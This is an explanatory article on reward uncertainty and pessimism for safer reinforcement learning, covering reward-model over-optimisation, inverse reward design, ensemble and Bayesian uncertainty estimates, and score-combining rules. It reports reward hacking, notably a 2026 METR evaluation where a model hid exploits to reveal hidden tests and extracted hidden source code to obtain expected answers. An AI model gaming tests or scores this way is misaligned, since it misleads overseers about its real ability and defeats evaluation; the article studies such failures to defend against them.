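# Reward uncertainty and deference to other agents in safer reinforcement learning

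## Why maximising a single fixed reward goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, its *reward*. The rule by which it picks an action in each situation is its *policy*. Somebody has to write the reward down or estimate it from data, and the result seldom matches what the people concerned want. An agent that maximises this reward tends to settle on behaviour that exploits the mismatch for the highest score. Since 2016 researchers have worked on two remedies: keeping the agent uncertain about what its reward should be, and having it consult, obey or take account of humans and other agents.

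The *true reward* is the one that would express what those people want, and nobody writes it down in full. The *proxy reward* is the written or learned one that the agent maximises. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built the gap between them into a set of small test worlds, grids of at most ten cells by ten. The agent observes one reward, while a hidden "performance function" scores how well it does what the designers wanted. After some tuning, two standard learning agents of the time collected the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score where the two differed. The experimenters expected this, since neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with such a gap.

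### Learning the reward from people

For many tasks, nobody can write even a decent proxy by hand. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes learning a reward function, called a *reward model*, from a user's feedback and then training a policy to maximise it. For a language model, the reward model is usually a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the one they prefer. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is appealing because people can often judge an outcome they could not have produced themselves.

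A cheaper way to use a reward model needs no further training of the policy. *Best-of-n* draws n candidate outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With either method, engineers track how far the outputs have moved from those of the original policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 candidates moves the output distribution about 6 units, or nats. In reinforcement learning the designer can charge the agent for that distance. This *KL penalty* changes the quantity to maximise from the estimated reward to

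$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference policy (usually the starting one) and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty.

### Errors and omissions

A bad proxy does harm in two ways, and fixing one may not help with the other. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. One is *reward hacking*, in which the agent exploits an error in the proxy. For example, the robot can shut its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no messes, or make more messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans.

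A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path if that saves any time. This can happen even when the reward measures box-moving correctly, because the reward omits the vase. The damage is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the proxy reward leaves out and that people may care about. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the reward would still omit the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else in the building.

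In one of the gridworlds, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. A box blocks the way, and the quick route pushes it into a corner from which the agent can never retrieve it. The hidden score deducts 10 points for this, but the visible reward does not, so the agent takes the quick route.

### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens when an agent optimises a learned proxy too hard. The researchers worked at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation, so the numbers are dated, but the general pattern has held. Tracking the true reward throughout an experiment would have taken an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, to stand in for the human labellers. The gold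 model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored it with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

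with separate constants a and b for each method. The constant a sets the early gain and b governs how soon the gain runs out. The best-of-n curve is a parabola: it peaks at d = a/2b, and at d = a/b all the improvement has gone. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, which makes it a real prediction and more than a fit after the fact.

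Larger proxy models and more labels delayed the damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

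The experimenters attribute most of the fall in true reward to optimisation moving the policy towards outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the old correlations fail. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Simple noise in the proxy could make true reward rise more slowly, but could not make it fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) of a point of true reward, and this fraction is never negative.

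The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train the policy directly from preference data, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Neither experiment could measure the gap that arises when people give labels that do not match what they want, as they sometimes do, because a gold model stands in for the labels people give.

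### A case from 2026

The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and Gao and colleagues cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that could. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. On some of the purpose-built tests, the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up.

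| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. One reason is that only five of the test's 228 tasks were designed to last 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But the widest gap in the table, a factor of more than twenty, comes purely from whether results are scored by what the tests recorded or by what the testers meant. The model exploited an evaluation score, so the gap does not show which training reward, if any, taught it to cheat. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat.

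### Two proposals from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists several possible cures for side effects, including two precursors of the methods that follow. Under the name "reward uncertainty", Amodei and colleagues proposed giving the agent a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. People have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better. A distribution that reflects this would give the agent a reason to leave things alone. The difficulty they raised was choosing a baseline against which to measure change. Comparison with the starting state would lead the agent to resist natural changes and everyone else's actions. Comparison with doing nothing is also a problem, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box is not really being passive.

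The other proposal, "multi-agent approaches", starts from the point that there is no need to prevent a side effect everyone likes. The concern is harm to somebody's interests, so the agent should model the other agents around it, including humans, and avoid harming them. The main example was an early form of what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a human and an agent work together towards the human's goals. The difficulty here was practical, because nobody was close to building a system that could model other people well enough to avoid side effects in general.

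The paper presents both ideas as remedies for omissions from the reward function. Its suggestions for reward hacking include combining several reward functions, though it notes that one bad behaviour might fool all of them. A year later, in the gridworlds paper, Leike and colleagues described reward uncertainty more broadly, with the agent treating its stated reward as evidence about the true one. On that reading, reward uncertainty covers errors in the stated reward as well as omissions.

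### When uncertainty changes nothing

It is tempting to think that an uncertain agent must be a cautious one. It need not be. Let the agent hold a probability distribution over reward functions R, and let $J_R(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy π can expect if R is the true one, with rewards t steps ahead shrunk by a factor $\gamma^t$. Write $\bar R(s)$ for the average, over the agent's distribution, of the reward in state s. Then for every fixed policy

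$$\mathbb{E}_R[J_R(\pi)] = \mathbb{E}_R\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(S_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_R[R(S_t)]\Big] = J_{\bar R}(\pi).$$

The first equality holds by definition. The second swaps the order of two averages, one over reward functions and one over the states $S_t$ that the agent may visit, which is valid when rewards are bounded and either γ is below 1 or the task ends. The third substitutes the definition of $\bar R$. Since the first and last expressions are equal for every policy, a policy that is best under uncertainty is also best for an agent that is certain the reward function is the average, $\bar R$. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general form, adapting a result from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir).

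Averaging can still be useful, because the average can differ from the agent's best single guess. But the agent is again maximising one fixed reward. If the distribution is wrong, the average is wrong too, and the agent will exploit it like any other proxy. The result also makes the first of the 2016 proposals a little less significant, because for an agent that maximises expected reward and never learns more, a distribution on which most changes are bad has exactly the same effect as an ordinary penalty on change.

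Reward uncertainty is useful in the two cases where the proof does not hold. First, the swap requires the states the agent visits to be independent of which R is true. An agent that picks up evidence about R on the way and acts on it violates that condition. Second, the proof covers only agents that maximise average reward. A *pessimistic* agent, which marks an action down when its reward is uncertain, maximises something else.

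In a small example, action A is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, while action B is worth 1 for certain. The expected value of A is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes A and accepts a one-in-five chance of −30. A worst-case agent compares −30 with 1 and takes B. Suppose the agent can first ask a human which value of A is the true one, the answer is always right, and asking reduces its reward by 0.5. It then takes A if the value is +10 and B if it is −30, for an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.5 = 7.7.

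| Agent | What it does | Expected reward | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected reward | takes A | 2 | −30 |
| Guards against the worst case | takes B | 1 | 1 |
| Can ask first | asks, then chooses | 7.7 | 0.5 |

Asking would be worthwhile if it reduced reward by less than 6.2. The pessimist, by contrast, gives up expected reward for safety, and would still refuse A if the chance of the bad outcome were one in a million.

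Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied an agent that learns nothing more about its reward until a human, unprompted, reveals all of it at some later moment. They proved that the value of a policy then splits into two parts: the average reward it collects before that moment, and its ability afterwards to pursue whichever reward turns out to be the true one. An agent that expects correction therefore has a reason to avoid actions that close off options, such as smashing vases. As the delay before correction grows towards infinity, the second part vanishes, and the agent can do no better than maximise the average reward.

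### The steps of the task

The designer of an uncertain agent first estimates a range of possible rewards, commonly with an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models. Next, the designer chooses a rule for acting under that uncertainty and decides how much performance to give up for pessimism. The designer then has to test for mistakes that all the estimates share, because these do not show up as disagreement, and to protect what all the estimates leave out, including other people's interests.

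The remaining steps concern deference, which means leaving a decision to someone else when the agent could act alone. The designer first decides when the agent should accept a human veto, which researchers study using a model called the off-switch game, and when it should stop and ask for help. Next, the designer considers how the agent and a person can work together to find out the person's goal while the agent is already acting on it. The last step covers cases where several people want different things, or where the agent might consult other AI systems.

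## Estimating a range of possible reward functions

Uncertainty about the reward helps an agent only if the agent is fairly sure about the situations its designer considered and unsure about the rest. Designers mostly estimate this uncertainty from an existing reward function or from people's comparisons of outputs. People's behaviour is also evidence, and it matters most when the agent works alongside them.

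### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. In its running example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects maps of dirt and grass, and her reward works well on those. It also implies some value for driving over lava, but that value is arbitrary, because she never thought about lava. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the rewards Alice might have meant from the reward she wrote and the maps she expected.

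The method describes a route $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of squares of each terrain on it, and takes the reward of a route to be a weighted sum, $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. Alice's written weights are $\tilde w$ and the true weights are $w^*$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the routes that the robot would take on the training map $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde w$. The probability that Alice writes $\tilde w$ is then

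$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\eta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big).$$

In words, she is more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces on the training map, as judged by the true reward. The number η expresses how good a designer she is. At η = 0 she writes a reward at random, and as η grows she almost always picks the best one available. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over the true weights:

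$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\eta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\eta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(w')\big)\,dw',$$

where $\tilde\phi(w')$ holds the average features that some other written reward $w'$ would have produced.

The normalising term Z(w) is the hardest part to compute. In most Bayesian problems this term is the same for every hypothesis and cancels out, but here it depends on w, so the computer must recalculate it for each candidate. Each value is an integral over every reward Alice could have written, and every point in that integral requires solving a planning problem to find the robot's routes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a finite sample of possible rewards. The other uses a simpler term from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward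 from observed behaviour. This amounts to assuming that Alice gave the robot η demonstrations with average features $\tilde\phi$.

If the training map has no lava, every route on it has a lava count of zero, so the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and Z(w). If the prior also treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior. The robot is then as unsure about lava as it was before it read Alice's reward, even though she gave lava a definite number.

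### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their robot on grid maps. It planned for the worst case among reward functions sampled from the posterior, because averaging over the posterior would have discarded the uncertainty. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared how often this robot entered lava with how often a robot that took the written reward literally did.

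In the simplest version, the robot had a ready-made lava detector. In another, it had two sensors that agreed about every terrain in training, but at test time one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its reward function literally could then hack its reward. Inverse reward design reduced both failures. The robot mostly avoided the lava, and it headed for targets on which both sensors agreed.

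Two harder versions removed the detectors, so each square produced only 50 noisy numbers. When Alice fitted a linear reward directly to those numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, the results nearly matched those from the easy versions. When she instead trained a classifier to identify the terrain and then assigned a reward to each type, every method did much worse. The classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square for a target, and the inference now had to work through a non-linear step.

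The robot also did substantially better when it took the worst case across its samples separately at each step than when it took it once for the whole route. The researchers' explanation is that a whole-route worst case needs a single sampled reward function that gives low reward to every risky terrain, while the step-by-step version needs only one such sample per terrain.

These results are encouraging, but the designer was simulated and her mistakes followed the assumed formula. Real designers probably make systematic mistakes, and the researchers left tests with people for later work. The posterior is also useless if none of the candidate reward functions is close to the true one, which is likely when the features are badly chosen. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

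Two papers collect more evidence from the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) asks her to choose between candidate reward functions. It picks the questions expected to be most informative and updates the posterior after each answer. This substantially outperformed the original method in test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has her write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats each reward as an observation. Both methods help with lava only if some question or environment involves it.

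### Learning from comparisons

For language models, the evidence is usually people's comparisons of responses, and the standard statistical model of those comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. Given a prompt x and two responses y and y′, it sets the probability that a person prefers y at

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 points has a probability of about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ is the other one. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change this loss, because it depends only on the differences between scores.

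A probability of 0.5 from the formula means only that the two responses have equal scores. People may be evenly split on the pair, or the model may have seen nothing like either response and given both the same score by accident. The probability is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how uncertain the model is about the scores themselves. Many parameter settings fit the training data about equally well but disagree on new inputs, and ordinary training keeps only one of them.

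A reward model's score also doesn't show how uncertain the model is. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that trained for too long against a proxy reward model and ended up repeating phrases about ensuring quality and integrity. The proxy scored this text at 7.1, while a stronger gold reward model scored it at −0.9.

### Missing data and real disagreement

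Doubt about a comparison can come from a shortage of data or from people who really do want different things. Statisticians call the doubt that more data would remove *epistemic* and the remainder *aleatoric*. If Y is 1 when a person prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and θ stands for the unknown parameters of the reward model, the total variance splits into the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

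Suppose two ensembles both put the average probability at 0.5.

| Predictions of the members | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The two rows have the same average prediction but call for different responses. In the top row, the members agree that people are split, and more labels would confirm this. In the bottom row, the members disagree about what people want, and more labels would help.

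An ensemble can also be designed to represent disagreement between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a group of reward functions so that the share that score a response higher than its alternative matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The spread then reflects differences in people's views, so more data should not shrink it. The target shares are noisy when few people label each pair. If 70% of the population prefers a response, the share observed among five annotators has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

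A cautious agent that mistakes disagreement among people for its own ignorance will avoid every topic on which they differ, and asking for more labels will not change this. An agent that makes the opposite mistake may settle for a compromise when a few more questions would have found a clear answer.

### Ways of estimating the uncertainty

The simplest method is to train an ensemble of reward models and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same data and had them score one short, factual answer about who created Superman. The scores varied widely. Because there are so few comparisons and training is partly random, each run learns a slightly different reward function.

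Training many large models takes a lot of compute, so most designers build all their reward models on one pre-trained language model and vary only a small part. They might train several small networks, called heads, on the language model's *embedding* (internal representation) of the prompt and response. They might also train several sets of LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights that take little compute to train. With Monte Carlo dropout, designers train only one model and switch off random parts of it at each prediction, which gives many slightly different scores.

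Small ensembles give poor estimates of even their own spread. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the relative error of the estimated variance at √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, which is about 71% for five members and 32% for 20. Bradley–Terry training is also unaffected by adding a constant to every score, so two members can agree on every comparison while one scores everything 5 points higher. Unless the designer centres the scores, that offset looks like disagreement.

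Bayesian methods need only one model. Training finds the weights that fit the data best, and the *Laplace approximation* then measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from those values. Where the fit hardly worsens, the data do little to constrain the weights, so the approximation gives them a wide range. The result is a normal distribution over the weights, which gives each response a mean reward and a variance. Yang and colleagues applied this to the LoRA adapters of a trained reward model with 70 million parameters and drew up to 12,500 candidate answers for each of 1,000 prompts. With the plain reward model, picking the highest-scoring answer from more and more candidates eventually lowered the gold score. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty helped considerably, and the penalty grew with the number of candidates.

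A *Bayesian last layer* applies the same idea to the final step of the model alone. If z is the embedding and the reward is $\theta^\top z$, a common simplified version puts the uncertainty at

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top,$$

where λ sets the strength of the prior and the sum runs over the training comparisons. Take λ = 1 and 99 comparisons whose responses differ by one unit along a single direction. A response one unit along that direction has an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1. A response one unit along a direction that no comparison has explored has an uncertainty of 1, just as the lava weight kept its prior. The cost is one pass through the model and a matrix multiplication. But the method takes the embedding for granted, so if a good answer and a clever imitation have the same embedding, it cannot tell them apart.

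A single reward model with *mean-and-variance heads* learns to output both an expected reward and a variance. This takes little compute and suits noisy or contested judgements. But the variance is also a learned prediction, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, as the mean can. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that combined these heads with ensembles to represent both noise in the judgements and the model's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

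*Quantile regression* estimates several points of the reward distribution, such as the values below which 10%, 50% and 90% of rewards fall. For the 90% point, the training loss is 0.9 for each unit the estimate is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a correction called conformal prediction. They set aside some scored responses, count how many gaps between neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to cover the required share of those responses' scores, and use that number for new responses. The method requires numerical scores for training, and its intervals stay wide wherever people's scores differ, however much data there is.

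Conformal prediction guarantees that a 90% interval contains the reward at least 90% of the time on average, if new responses are exchangeable with the ones set aside for calibration, meaning that their order carries no information. If one response in ten is strange, intervals that cover every ordinary response and miss every strange one still meet this guarantee. Pan and colleagues also prove coverage for individual responses, but only in the limit of unlimited calibration data and with further assumptions, including accurate quantiles. The bigger problem is exchangeability, because optimising against the reward model moves the policy away from the responses set aside, which makes the guarantee weakest where over-optimisation begins.

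| Method | What the spread mainly reflects | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Disagreement between training runs | Several models, adapters or heads | Mistakes that all members share |
| Laplace approximation | Weights that the data leave open | One model plus a curvature calculation | Fits very different from the one found |
| Bayesian last layer | Directions the comparisons did not explore | One pass and a matrix product | Errors in the embedding |
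| Mean-and-variance head | Noise and differences of opinion | One model with an extra output | Its own ignorance of new inputs |
| Quantile regression | Range and shape of the scores | One model with several outputs | Inputs unlike the calibration data |

### How well the estimates work

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early and discouraging test of ensembles. They trained each ensemble member on people's comparisons of text summaries. Every member started from the same pre-trained language model, which had 417 million parameters (small even at the time), but each had a different random final layer and a different random half of the data. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When it gave a probability of about 80%, people agreed about 80% of the time. But when the researchers used disagreement among the members to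 choose which 4,096 comparisons to label, the resulting reward model was no better than one trained on a random selection.

To find out why, they trained an "oracle" model on all the human data and used it to label comparisons for new ensembles. Because they knew the oracle's exact probabilities, they could measure each ensemble's error directly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36 with 42. Even the best correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pre-trained model, and suggested pre-training several models. They tested only one task, but their result is still a good reason not to assume that disagreement indicates error.

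*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich published in February, made the broader comparison that the field had lacked, covering ensembles of 20 small heads, ensembles of 8 LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. They started from either Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or versions with up to 8 billion already tuned as reward models. They limited the LoRA ensembles and dropout to models with at most 4 billion parameters because of the compute required.

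The researchers gave each response a reward interval and counted a prediction as confident if the two intervals in a pair did not overlap. Writing CT and CF for the shares of all comparisons that were confidently right and confidently wrong, and W for the share that was right overall, their ranking score is

$$\frac{CT}{W + 0.2(1-W)} - \frac{CF}{(1-W) + 0.2W}.$$

A model that is right on 80% of comparisons, and is confidently right on 40% of all comparisons and confidently wrong on 4%, scores 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36, or about 0.37.

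The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on one of the three datasets. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The Bayesian last layer and the small heads both depend on a fixed embedding, and they did much better when it came from a model already tuned for rewards. With a generic model, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which can change the embedding as they learn. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

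The practical advice for designers is to start from a good reward model and try the methods that need the least compute before the others. However, the researchers used their judgement to set the interval widths, multiplying the estimated uncertainty by 2 for the small heads and dropout but by 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer, and this affects how many predictions count as confident. They also tested on a fixed benchmark and did not train a policy against the rewards. So *RewardUQ* does not overturn the 2022 result, and its emphasis on the starting model fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion that pre-training limits what an ensemble can reveal.

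### Checking calibration on held-out comparisons

A reward model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often people actually make each choice. The usual test takes comparisons that the model did not train on, sorts the predictions into bins (often ten) and computes the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\big|,$$

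where $n_m$ of the n predictions fall into bin m. Suppose 200 of 1,000 predictions average 0.85, but people made the predicted choice in only 75% of those cases. That bin adds 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the error.

Each comparison should appear in both orders, with the label reversed in the second copy, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) stored every pair with the preferred item second, so its calibration charts cover only half of the probability range. For choices among more than two responses, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends the calculation to whole rankings and parts of rankings.

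Designers can often correct poor calibration with little effort. *WildReward* (2026) converts the gap between two scores into a probability with the formula σ(a × gap + b). It fits a and b on half of a benchmark's pairs and tests on the other half, where the calibration error was 2.76%. The split is essential because testing on the pairs used for fitting would understate the error. Hahami and colleagues trace part of the problem to the labels, which record the same choice whether a person is 51% or 99% sure. They recommend keeping the stated confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label.

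Calibration error has to be reported alongside accuracy, because a model that always answers 0.5 is useless but has zero calibration error when each pair of responses is included in both orders. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

| Model with 32 billion parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
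| Baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Probabilistic reward model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| The same, with further training on rating levels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

Checking the calibration of the average prediction also doesn't test the estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving's ensemble had well-calibrated average predictions but poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* therefore also checks the upper and lower bounds, and adds to the error whenever the observed frequency in a bin falls outside them. Very wide bounds pass this test automatically, so it is only informative together with the share of confident predictions. A more direct check is to sort held-out pairs by estimated uncertainty and see whether the error rises with it. Several labels per pair help here, because with only one the designer cannot tell a mistaken prediction from an annotator with an unusual opinion.

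The choice of held-out pairs matters as much as the formula. Designers can learn little about a heavily optimised policy's responses from pairs that the original policy produced. A designer who plans to pick the best of 1,000 candidates should have people compare some of the responses picked this way.

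## Choosing actions when the reward is uncertain

An ensemble of reward models gives each response several scores, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning both need a single number to maximise. The rule that combines the scores determines how much disagreement between the models affects that number. Suppose ten reward models score two answers, a suspect one and a plain one. Eight models give the suspect answer 2 and the other two give it −3, while all ten give the plain answer 0.8. The suspect answer may be excellent, or it may exploit a flaw that the eight models share.

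### Rules for combining the scores

The simplest rule is to choose the answer with the highest mean reward across the models. The suspect answer's mean is (8 × 2 − 2 × 3)/10 = 1.0, which is higher than the plain answer's, so the agent prefers it. Averaging works better than trusting one model because it cancels errors that differ from model to model, but the choice doesn't depend on how much the models disagree.

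Worst-case optimisation takes the minimum, which is −3 here. This suits a designer who thinks that any one of the models might be the right one. The minimum tends to fall further below the mean as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores for a response are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 below the mean and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below it. A member that scores everything lower than the others do will set the minimum every time, unless the designer centres the scores first.

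Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the mean score. The variance of the suspect answer is (8 × 1² + 2 × 4²)/10 = 4, so its final score is 1 − 4λ, and the agent switches to the plain answer once λ exceeds 0.05. This rule uses all ten scores and lets the designer adjust caution smoothly. But it penalises scores above the mean as heavily as scores below it. An answer that eight models score 0 and two score 5 also has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, so it gets the same final score as the suspect answer, although no model gives it a negative score.

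The remaining two rules use only the low end of the scores. One takes a lower quantile. This is crude with ten models, because the suspect answer gets −3 at any quantile below 20% and jumps to 2 above that. The other takes a tail average (conditional value at risk), which is the mean of a chosen share of the worst scores. The worst half of the suspect answer's scores are two of −3 and three of 2, which average 0.

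| Rule | Score of the suspect answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | Ignores disagreement |
| Minimum | −3.0 | Discards all scores but one |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −1.0 | Penalises good surprises too |
| 10% quantile | −3.0 | Jumps when there are few models |
| Average of the worst half | 0.0 | Needs enough models to cover the low end |

None of these rules helps if no model in the ensemble flags the suspect answer. If one in five reward models would flag it, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of including none that would, and every rule in the table would then give the answer a score of 2.

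### One formula for three of the rules

Designers had mostly treated these rules as rules of thumb. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived the first three from a single formula, in a theoretical paper without experiments. They imagine an adversary who replaces the designer's distribution of rewards, p, with another distribution, Q. The adversary wants the average reward to be as low as possible but pays a cost for moving away from p. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

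$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}.$$

To solve this, let $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define a tilted distribution $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which gives extra weight to low rewards. Writing out the divergence between Q and Q* and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log Z.$$

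Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q equals Q*. The minimum is therefore

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

A large β heavily penalizes the adversary for any change to p. For the suspect answer, the adversary's best choice at β = 10 raises the weight on the two low scores from 20% to only 29%, compared with 97% at β = 1. As β goes to infinity, Q* approaches p and the formula gives the mean.

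For the opposite limit, take K models with scores $R_i$ and move the lowest score, $R_{\min}$, outside the logarithm:

$$\tilde r = R_{\min} - \beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} e^{-(R_i - R_{\min})/\beta}\Big).$$

As β approaches zero, the term for every model scoring above the minimum vanishes. If m models share the lowest score, the logarithm approaches log(m/K), and its product with β approaches zero, leaving only the minimum.

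The third rule comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

Here μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ the third central moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero, so the pessimistic score is exactly the mean minus the variance over 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

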